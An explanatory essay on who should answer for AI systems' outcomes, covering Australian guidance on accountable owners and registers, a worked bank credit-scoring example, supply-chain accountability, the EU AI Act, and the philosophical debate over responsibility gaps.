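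The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies twelve months from that date to appoint the owners and create a register of them. The owner must ensure that the agency assesses the system's impact, monitors the system and rechecks the assessment after a material change. For a high-risk use, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires a board or senior executive to govern the system and receive a review at least once a year. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to bring existing uses under the policy.

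Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, an agency may split the owner's role between its business and technology areas, change the owner as the system moves through its lifecycle, and let the owner delegate tasks. Each option is reasonable on its own, but an agency that used all three could end up with two current owners, a former owner and several delegates. It would then need good records to show who had decided what.

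### The records that make a person traceable

The basic record is a register, a list of an organisation's AI systems. The National AI Centre recommends that each entry include the accountable people, the system's purpose and limits, the origin of its data, the test results and the review dates. Federal agencies must include the owner's name and email address, and they send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. This lets another part of government identify the owner, though a member of the public affected by the system may not be able to.

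A register also needs to record who held each role and when. The *Administrative Review Tribunal* page on APS AI Tracker, a site that follows agencies' published AI statements, shows that the tribunal replaced its chief information officer with its chief operating officer as accountable official in December 2025, and switched back in February 2026. If the tribunal's records listed only the current holder, someone investigating a decision from January 2026 would question the wrong officer.

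Decision logs cover individual cases. The Digital Transformation Agency's *11. Accountability* tells agencies to consider what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning wherever a decision calls for judgement. A log that contains only the outcome and a username identifies the decision-maker but omits the reasoning they could be questioned about.

Model documentation often takes the form of a model card, a short document on what a model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it performs badly. The National AI Centre asks developers to share this kind of information with deployers. Somebody has to keep it current, which costs money, so the Responsible AI Toolkit from Tradewind AI prompts buyers to check that they and the vendor have budgeted for updating model cards and a traceability matrix. The matrix is a table that typically links each requirement to the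 tests that show whether the system meets it.

Sign-offs connect these documents to people. A signature on a test report shows who accepted the results, and a written reason shows what that person thought the results proved. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) calls impact assessments promising because they describe a system's potential and actual harms and provide a way to identify who must remedy them. It also warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical measures. The warning about self-assessment applies to all the records described here, because the people whose conduct may later be questioned usually write them.

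### One system through every phase

Suppose a large bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a vendor. The tool recommends approving or refusing each personal loan application. A lending officer reviews every recommended refusal and can overturn it. The head of consumer lending is accountable for the tool and reports to the retail executive, who is a registered accountable person under the finance regime. The table applies the guidance to the OECD's seven phases, although no Australian rule prescribes these job titles or this exact division of work.

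| Phase | Who decides | Who signs | What the bank records | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Head of consumer lending, on whether to use a tool and who will review refusals | Retail executive | Purpose, alternatives, likely effects on applicants | Retail executive, by rejecting the project |
| Data | Vendor's data lead, on training data; bank's data manager, on customer data | Each for their own data | Sources, dates, permissions, groups with little data | Data manager, by withholding customer data |
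| Building or adapting | Vendor's model lead, on the model; head of consumer lending, on the cut-off score | Each for their own choice | Model card, version, cut-off and the reasons for it | Head of consumer lending, by declining delivery |
| Testing | Model risk manager, on the pass marks and whether the tool meets them | Model risk manager | Pass marks set in advance, results for different groups, failures | Model risk manager, by blocking release |
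| Deployment | Head of consumer lending | Head of consumer lending | Authorisation for a specific version, reasons, officers' training | Head of consumer lending |
| Operation and monitoring | Lending officer, on each recommended refusal; operations manager, on the tool's performance | Officer for each refusal; operations manager for each monthly review | Inputs, score, version, officer's reasons, complaints, updates | Officer, for one refusal; operations manager, for the whole tool |
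| Retirement | Head of consumer lending | Retail executive | Date, reason, replacement process, records to keep | Operations manager, who disconnects the tool |

The vendor appears in only two rows, but it made choices that the bank cannot easily check. The National AI Centre recommends asking a supplier for its test methods and results, then comparing them with the bank's own criteria. How far the vendor should answer for those choices is a question about accountability between companies.

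Suppose the tool recommends refusing a self-employed electrician with a good income, and a lending officer confirms the refusal. The electrician complains and sends two years of tax returns, which show that the refusal was a mistake. An investigator at the bank can then trace the mistake back from the refusal.

The decision log has the officer's name and the reason "below cut-off", which only repeats the tool's recommendation. The application data are accurate, so nobody mistyped the income. The log also shows that version 4.2 of the model produced the score, but the head of consumer lending had authorised version 4.1. The test report for 4.1 covers self-employed applicants and records no problem with them. The vendor had mentioned in its update notice that 4.2 gave more weight to irregular deposits. The operations manager received the notice and let the update go live without asking for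 new tests.

The investigator has different questions for different people. The operations manager has to explain why a change to the treatment of income didn't seem to need testing. The head of consumer lending has to explain why an update could reach customers without a new authorisation. The officer has to explain the empty review, and may reasonably reply that the bank allowed three minutes for each file. The model risk manager tested the version the bank had asked about, and so has little to explain. Without these records, the bank would probably have questioned only the officer, whose name was on the refusal.

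Because the log includes the version number, the bank can also find every self-employed applicant it has refused since the update and look at those cases again, even if it never settles who was most at fault. The National AI Centre recommends that the people who review complaints be able to trigger redress where there is an obligation to provide it, so the electrician should not have to wait for the inquiry to end.

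This trail depends on the vendor's notice, which many banks might not have. APRA found limited evidence that contracts with AI suppliers specifically covered audit rights, model updates or incident notification. If the vendor had changed the model without telling anyone, the trail could have ended with an unexplained drop in approvals. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to monitor vendors' changes and suggests using contracts to get information about updates. Even a complete trail shows who accepted the model more reliably than why the model gave the electrician a low score, so the National AI Centre advises organisations to choose more explainable systems where possible.

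### Names without authority

A bank could fill in every cell of that table and still treat its staff unfairly. If it named the lending officer as accountable for the tool, it could blame someone who had not chosen the model, could not suspend it and had three minutes for each file. Critics object that naming people in this way produces scapegoats, and operators of automated systems are especially at risk.

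Under Australian guidance, the person named must also have authority. The National AI Centre pairs each accountable person with defined authority, skills and resources. The Digital Transformation Agency says accountable officials should have the authority and influence to put the policy into effect. APRA and ASIC go further. They say accountability statements must describe how accountability works in practice, and accountable persons in a company's subsidiaries should come only from the most senior executive level. The lending officer's name would appear in the decision log as evidence, but the bank could not register the officer with the regulators in place of the retail executive.

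The answer is weaker for the owners of AI uses in government. The Digital Transformation Agency requires owners of high-risk uses to be able to identify and manage risks, but its standard does not expressly give any owner the power to stop a system. An agency may record who has that power when it assesses the system's impact, but under the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance, this part of the assessment creates no new requirements for specific roles. An owner could therefore be accountable for monitoring a harmful system and still have to persuade someone else to switch it off.

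Seniority does not guarantee control either. MinterEllison observes that complex models make it harder for an executive to demonstrate the effective oversight that the finance regime requires. The best reply is that an executive who cannot understand a tool well enough to oversee it can decline to authorise it, and so can fairly be asked to defend the choice to sign. But an executive whose competitors all use such tools may not feel free to refuse. In the same letter in which it demanded better control, APRA warned that failing to embrace AI could put a business at a strategic disadvantage.

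Before it deploys a tool, a bank can check for scapegoats by comparing what each person signs for with what that person can stop. The retail executive and the head of consumer lending can halt the project or the tool, so they can fairly answer for it. The lending officer can overturn a refusal but cannot suspend the tool. The bank can ask the officer to justify a review, provided it allowed enough time for one, but it should ask someone else about the model.

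## The case for holding organisations and supply chains answerable

Checking whether people can stop what they sign for works well inside one company. It helps less when someone at another company made the decisive choice, or when harm came from several reasonable choices that nobody considered together. Some researchers therefore argue that organisations and their supply chains should answer for what AI systems do, and that accountability should not rest mainly on individuals.

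### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) rejects the usual responses, which were to blame the head of the hierarchy or the group as a whole, and argues for judging each official by what that person caused and chose. Writers on AI often cite the problem in favour of organisational accountability, although Thompson did not draw that conclusion from it.

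The philosopher Philip Pettit claimed that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are drawn too quickly and result mainly from the method used to reach them. Organisations can be held accountable without settling this dispute, because a company can explain its conduct, answer questions and face consequences whether or not it is a moral agent. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts that a regulator could fine the company either way.

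### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the habit of blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning, where a program derives its rules from data.

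Software was the work of many people long before machine learning. Separate teams write separate modules, often building on outsiders' code, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware that can also fail. A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. According to Ethics Unwrapped's teaching case *Therac-25*, the US Food and Drug Administration responded by restructuring its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, a remedy aimed at organisations more than at any programmer.

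Machine learning adds more people whose decisions shape the system. Some define the task and choose the data, and others choose the type of model. Developers then train many versions and keep whichever scores best on a measure they chose. Bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose among versions. Many companies also start from a model that another company trained, such as Google's language model BERT, and so inherit the decisions of everyone who worked on it. If the original developer was vague about intended uses and the second company chose a bad one, both may be at fault.

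Programmers have long described bugs as inevitable, which suggests nobody has to answer for them. The excuse is more convincing in machine learning, because even a good model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is right 94% of the time. If a patient complains about a missed cancer, the developers can reply that the model is performing as promised. If the patient won't accept an average as an excuse for an individual harm, the developers can call the miss a bug. Both replies leave out the people who decided a 6% error rate was acceptable.

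People can also blame the computer by appealing to chance. Developers usually train a model on examples in random order. In one experiment that Cooper and colleagues cite, changing only this order made a surprising difference to how well a model detected tumours. A developer who blames a missed tumour on randomness may be overlooking a decision to release the model without measuring that variation.

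"Ownership without liability" describes companies that claim strong property rights in their software but use the licence terms to deny responsibility for what it does. Vendors of machine learning systems also cite trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors, much as the owners of Houston's teacher-rating system kept its workings from the teachers.

All four barriers make it harder to find a blameworthy individual, which is the main argument for holding organisations answerable. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at every stage of development. They also favour strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm must compensate the victim, even if no one proves fault. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often no one answers for a harm. They do not think the barriers are permanent. Many computer scientists, for example, chose to treat discrimination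 as something developers should correct, when they could have dismissed discriminatory results as an unavoidable bug.

### Chains of suppliers

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that AI now often comes from several companies that each keep control of their own component. These companies do not share a management, as colleagues in one company do. For example, a university may buy exam-monitoring software that relies on Amazon's facial recognition service. The university has a contract with the software company but probably none with Amazon. *No One to Blame* (2026), a literature review, likewise distinguishes the diffusion of responsibility within organisations from its diffusion between them.

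The links between companies can change from one use to the next. If one service detects a face in a video, the system may call another company's service to identify the person, and then a third company's to record the sighting and send an alert. An investigator may only be able to work out which companies took part after the event.

Companies in an AI supply chain can usually identify the companies they deal with directly, and perhaps those one step beyond. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this visibility the accountability horizon. A model's developer cannot foresee every way customers will use it, and customers usually cannot inspect how the developer trained and tested the model. Often, nobody knows enough about both the model and its uses to assess the risks reliably. A company also cannot be sure which records to keep if it doesn't know who beyond this horizon might question it.

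*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not learn of a risk. Suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not know they have created it, or it may arise only when their components interact. The last is the hardest to deal with, because users would still not learn of the risk even if every supplier disclosed everything it knew.

Outside researchers also struggle to see the links. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships among about 9,700 organisations, using more than 13,000 public documents found by automated search. These relationships include investment and competition, so the map does not show that thousands of companies contribute to a typical product. It also omits private deals, which an accident investigator may need to know about.

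Control in these chains is uneven. A company's main product may depend on a large cloud provider, which depends little on any one customer. The provider can therefore offer non-negotiable contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim responsibility for its use. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that accountability should depend on who does what for whom, with particular attention to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would not hold every supplier responsible, because some services make no meaningful difference to the outcome, but they offer no method for identifying those services.

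Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, warn of a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. Regulators can sometimes still hold one of them responsible. They note that the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Joe Biden. Because the fine was for carrying the calls, the regulator could act against a company in the middle of the chain without first establishing who had built the voice software.

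### How developers see their part

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners from four continents about the harm their systems might do. The interviewees included employees of eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals with over 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and contributors to open-source projects.

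The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm but thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job. One, whose work was far from any end user, compared it to making a machine that produces pipe that a customer might turn into gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built translation demonstrations knew that the output could be biased, but placed final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients worked much closer to the users, but was glad to have programme managers as a buffer and thought engineers should stay out of conversations with customers.

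Widder and Nafus did not think the translation engineer was making excuses. They traced the general pattern largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can build without knowing much about the rest. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own module as out of scope. Teams commonly had contractors write their model cards. This makes the cards less useful as evidence, because the contractors may have made none of the choices the cards describe.

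Some engineers did act on their concerns. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. Another team was working on software to track garment workers when an engineer watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The team worried that the system would report the workers' breaks as idleness, so it gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus suggest strengthening the connections between companies, for instance by letting each company add to model cards and by having customers question their suppliers more closely.

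Their study cannot show how common these attitudes are, because they recruited partly through existing contacts and referrals, and all but one of the interviewees were men. But the interviews reveal a weakness in naming a person for each phase, since that person may sincerely believe a problem belongs to another phase.

### General-purpose models and open weights

Assigning people to phases is simplest when one organisation plans a system for one purpose and manages it until retirement. But the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, trains and tests it before most of its uses exist. Each company that builds on the model then does its own planning and testing, and its customers may do the same. If the resulting system causes harm, a dozen people at different companies could each be responsible for "testing" although none of them tested the combination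 that caused it.

System prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a language model, are one source of such combinations. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt but can see only its own. Suppose a software company tells a model to include safety warnings in medical answers, and a clinic using the software tells it to keep answers under fifty words. Both instructions are sensible, but together they might lead the model to leave out a warning.

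Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. This shifts control from the developer to those who deploy the model. One interviewee told Widder and Nafus that the whole point of open source was that you can't control what people do. The provider of a hosted service can monitor its use and change the model without asking customers. With open weights, a deployer can keep one version and test it for as long as it likes, but the original developer cannot recall the copies, so nobody can answer for the retirement phase as a whole.

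The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how developers release AI systems when deciding who should address which risks. This makes sense because the method of release affects who can intervene afterwards. Developers of open models should still answer for the training data, the tests and the decision to release, because they made those choices and are best placed to explain them.

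### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a binding law published in July 2024, divides duties between providers and deployers instead of by lifecycle phase. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, the text adopted in 2024 makes the provider responsible for risk management, training data, testing and documentation, and for designing the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs.

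Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the provider's duties when it puts its own brand on another company's system, modifies the system substantially or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A recruitment agency that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would be repurposing it in this way.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised an earlier draft of this rule. Under that draft, a deployer that repurposed a system would have faced training and testing requirements it could not meet, while the company that had trained the model might have faced none. They feared that such deployers would pretend to comply. Legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* notes. The chapter requires developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, although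 many open-source models are exempt.

The original provider must also help a deployer that has become the new provider, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. A sentence in the terms of use ruling out such uses could therefore leave the recruitment agency with all the provider's duties but not that help, which is close to what Cobbe and colleagues feared.

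It is too early to tell how well this division works. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and Mills reports that most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament.

### Named people inside answerable organisations

Defenders of individual accountability reply that a company can pay a fine without anyone in it changing anything. Shareholders bear the cost, and the manager who approved the system may approve the next one in the same way. Thompson adds that holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members as equally to blame or equally excused, which weakens their incentive to act responsibly. Individuals also have to carry out any reform.

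The commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 published a 567-page report on the events and the US government's response, and deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. The decision not to name any may have been politically sound, but Thompson argues that an analysis without individual responsibility is an inadequate guide for later decision makers.

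Thompson also rejects the excuse that "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excuses one person it excuses everyone. The engineers who pointed to the next company in the chain made a different argument with the same flaw, since nobody is answerable if everyone may do that. Executives also can't plead ignorance of a particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

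Thompson concedes that the damage from an organisational disaster often exceeds the sum of everyone's individual faults, and therefore proposes keeping the organisation open to sanctions while also holding individuals answerable. Under this proposal, investigators separate individual errors from defects in the organisation's structure, and specific people then become overseers who monitor that structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this job and another disaster follows, they answer for the neglect, however many other people contributed to the disaster. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which can conflict because people often learn most about an organisation by depending on those who work there.

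A combined scheme seems better than relying on companies or individuals alone, because the company can compensate people and particular employees have a personal reason to fix what went wrong. Australia's finance regime works somewhat like this, with duties for both companies and executives. But Thompson designed the scheme for organisations, and an overseer at a deployer cannot redesign a supplier or see past the accountability horizon. In an AI supply chain, companies would also need duties towards each other, such as reporting changes and sharing test results. Each company would need a named person to answer for those exchanges, and that person would have to ask what the engineers assumed the next company would check.

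*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility among companies according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The knowledge criterion could let a company reduce its share of responsibility by choosing not to find out what its customers do. Thompson does not accept deliberate or negligent ignorance as an excuse for individuals, and regulators could apply the same rule to companies. A small deployer may know about a flaw in a supplier's model but be unable to get the supplier to fix it. The person the deployer names can fairly answer for continuing to use the model, but the supplier should answer for the flaw.

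## The argument that no one can fairly answer for learning systems

A supplier can fairly answer for a flaw if somebody there could have found or prevented it. Some philosophers argue that when a system learns, there may be no such person. Everyone who built, sold and used it may have done their job well, and it may still harm someone in a way that none of them could have predicted. This is usually called a responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused by an AI system for which no person meets the normal conditions for blame. If such gaps exist, a rule that makes named people accountable for outcomes could punish them for bad luck.

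### The argument and its two best-known versions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system can behave in ways that nobody who built, sold or used it could control or foresee.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, for some of the harm that learning systems cause, nobody deserves blame.

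Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, its owner is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steered a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, people would treat the loss as an accident and share the cost.

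No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but could not have predicted this wait. The mistake also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because the lift learns by making mistakes. Human supervision won't always help. Matthias also describes a program that detects lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. These places need the program because they have no expert who could check every result.

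Some of these examples are weaker than they look. The cancer program's designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, so a healthy patient's false alarm results from a trade-off they chose and can defend. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might answer for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use. A bank that buys a scoring model with fixed weights can test the exact version it will run. But the tests won't cover every kind of applicant, and nobody can look up how a neural network will treat an unusual one, because it stores what it has learned as numbers, not readable rules.

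*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the argument to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the system had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose its target. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not really control them, but understand too little to deserve punishment.

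Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. It follows that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines and wanted morality and law to address the gap instead.

Sparrow's argument did not cover the weapons that existed in 2007. They resembled long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that shells will land off target. The argument applies only to a machine that really chooses its targets, and Sparrow admitted that it is unclear when a machine does so. Having a human approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but faster combat and fragile radio links would push armies to drop the requirement. Even with human approval, a pilot who fires because an AI system labelled an aircraft hostile is relying on a judgement the pilot did not make.

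### Four gaps, and what naming people can do about them

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that Matthias and Sparrow considered only one, culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the responsibility gaps to complex organisations, commercial secrecy and outsourcing as well as to machine learning.

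| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis made with an AI system |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a forum | A government agency that relies on a private company's system for its decisions |
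| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Managers who look only at the technical benefits of a product |

A rule requiring identifiable people would help most with public accountability. When an agency automates its decisions, much of the discretion moves from caseworkers, whom citizens can meet, to programmers and data analysts, whose work citizens rarely see. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention US states where private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. If an agency names an official who must explain such decisions, citizens at least know whom to ask. The official also needs a contract requiring the supplier to provide the information.

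Naming people would partly close the gap in active responsibility. Many of the engineers interviewed by Widder and Nafus believed that dealing with harm was somebody else's job. An engineer named in a register as responsible for testing cannot easily believe that about testing. But knowing about a duty isn't enough to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who know the law of war well but use a new AI weapon illegally because they have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

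The doctor's case is harder because the doctor cannot explain a tool they do not understand. Naming the doctor gives the patient someone to ask, but the doctor can at most explain why it seemed reasonable to rely on the tool, which may be all the patient wants to know.

Naming people cannot close the culpability gap directly, because listing someone in a register does not give them control or foresight. But it can shrink the gap. If a bank tells its model risk manager to check how a tool treats self-employed applicants and the manager doesn't do it, the manager is at fault for a resulting harm that might otherwise have seemed to be no one's fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the best way to address all four gaps together is to design for meaningful human control, which means keeping systems responsive to human reasons and traceable to people who understand their role.

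### Answering for the decision to use the system

Nobody is forced by the nature of a learning system to put it into use. Someone decides to do so, and that person can explain the decision even if they could not predict what the system would do. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, turns this into a precise reply to Sparrow. A commander controls an outcome if three things are true:

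- There is an order the commander can give.
- If the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, then loses contact with it. The commander does not control whether it bombs a particular building, because under the same order it might have attacked another target or none. But the commander does control whether there is any risk of a bombing, because the drone would stay on the ground without the order. The commander can therefore answer for taking that risk.

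Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. Responsibility also need not involve bad intentions. In another example, a mountain rescue commander orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber who will otherwise die, and both the climber and a ranger are killed. The commander has to justify the decision and may owe the families an apology, even if the decision was right.

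The bank's head of consumer lending is in a similar position. The head exposes applicants to a risk of wrongful refusal by authorising the scoring tool, but does not control whether the electrician or someone else is wrongly refused. It is fair to ask why the head considered that risk acceptable.

This reply defeats the claim that nobody can answer for what a learning system does, but it deals with control better than with foresight. Himmelreich argues that any commander can foresee that mistakes will sometimes happen, which is true but very general. A bank can expect some wrongful refusals without foreseeing that a model will penalise irregular deposits. Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk somebody accepted. The reply covers only people who had a choice about using the system, and the lending officer had none.

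### Accepting responsibility in advance

Sparrow objected to blaming the commander mainly because it would be unfair. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens answer that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Consent does remove some of the unfairness, since a general who accepts knows the terms and could have declined. But it can't make the general guilty, just as a parent who offers to take a child's punishment for stealing doesn't become a thief.

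People can take on duties by consent. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether someone can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so, much as a person gives permission by consenting. Instead of a blank check, it defends a milder form in which people make themselves answerable for the harm without accepting blame and punishment for it. This is more plausible, because a person can explain a harm without having caused it.

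Armies usually assign responsibility instead of waiting for someone to volunteer for it. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department centre for security studies, says that responsibility comes with command and that commanders cannot give it away. It warns that confidence scores and procedural checks can become a "moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as technically authorised and no longer as their own act.

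Attaching responsibility to a role is more dependable than relying on promises, but it is fair only if the role carries real authority. A lending officer who needs the job cannot realistically refuse a clause that makes them answerable for the model. Australia's finance regime judges even executives by whether they took reasonable steps, rather than holding them responsible for every failure.

### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

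In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say when one arises. Königs describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify or reduce its risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer couldn't have predicted the vehicle's movements but is plainly to blame for being careless, and would be even more to blame for knowingly taking a high risk or intending the harm. So a gap can arise only where everyone took due care. Those who believe in the gap must then identify conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine caused the harm but not if an autonomous one did.

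If there is no such conduct, the harm is an accident like the loss of the Mars vehicle, and only the frequency of such accidents is new. Matthias thought these cases were becoming more common, but did not count them. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take a similar view. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI, provided that its makers keep the risk to each person as low as is technologically feasible.

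Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes someone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges, when that is still under debate. If engineers set the standard themselves, they may honestly conclude that nobody was at fault because everyone did what engineers normally do. For this reason, courts in medical negligence cases have tended to stop relying only on professional opinion.

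This disagreement about due care matters more than the one about machine autonomy. Due care with an unpredictable system may mean testing it more, limiting where it operates or not using it at all. A stricter standard of care leaves fewer harms for which no one can fairly answer. For example, a hospital that let such a system set drug doses without extra testing or limits could not claim that a resulting overdose was nobody's fault.

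Königs also doubts that any remaining gaps would do much damage. He rejects the common worry that people who escape blame will become careless. A gap arises only when everyone was careful, so careless people can still be blamed and people still have a reason to take care. Sparrow argued that killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. Königs replies that armies can show respect in other ways, and that saving even one life would matter more than the message conveyed by using a weapon.

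Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, makes no sense if it bothers nobody. Much of this dispute is about how to define "gap". Königs accepts in a footnote that some people define a gap as a problematic absence of responsibility, and says the conclusion would then be that gaps do not exist. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, one about knowledge and the other about misaligned control. Separating them is useful in practice because a bank may know that a rented model treats some applicants badly and still be unable to correct it.

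Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* presents moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. It probably can, since people have long found ways to assign responsibility for new machines. But Matthias was concerned with justice, and a community that adapts by settling on someone to blame may still choose the wrong person.

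*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral cost. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will fail at least one of them, and may feel guilty for years. Handing such choices to a machine could reduce this burden, but Danaher argues that people get the full benefit only if they accept that some of the responsibility disappears.

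The relief that Danaher values is close to the moral insulation that DKI APCSS fears. But the harm in Danaher's hospital case is unavoidable, since one patient will go without the ventilator whoever decides, whereas a commander can often hold fire. Danaher's argument is therefore a good reason not to blame the doctor. The hospital should still answer questions, because somebody approved the rule the machine uses to rank patients, and the family of the patient who died can reasonably ask that person to defend it.

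### Answering for an outcome without being to blame

Principle 8 makes people accountable "for the outcomes" of AI systems, which need not mean that they deserve blame for every bad outcome. If it did, the responsibility-gap argument would be a serious objection. Accountability can involve at least three things: explaining what happened, repairing the damage, and accepting blame or punishment. Only the last requires fault. Someone who trips over a rug and breaks a friend's vase owes an apology and an offer to replace it, even though they did nothing wrong.

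Philosophers on both sides of the debate accept some version of this distinction. Himmelreich holds that a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. Königs separates blame from the moral duty to compensate, and questions whether it is always unjust to make blameless people pay for damage they have caused. Sparrow's argument is about who deserves punishment, so it leaves open who should explain the bombing to the soldiers' families or support them afterwards.

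The most defensible reading of Principle 8 is therefore that a bad outcome is enough to require explanation and repair, while blame depends on conduct. This reading gives effect to the word "outcomes" without blaming people who were careful. In the example of the bank whose well-tested tool turned away creditworthy applicants from one suburb, the people responsible for the tool should explain how this happened, and the bank should review the applications and make good any losses. If the tests were as thorough as anyone could expect, the team that ran them deserves no blame.

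The organisation should usually repair the harm, because it profits from the system and can afford to pay. Some laws already make organisations strictly liable. People have to explain what happened, however, and being questioned in public about a death can end someone's career even if the inquiry finds no fault. It is therefore fair to assign this duty only to people who had some say over the system, and organisations should make clear in advance that explaining a failure is not an admission of guilt.

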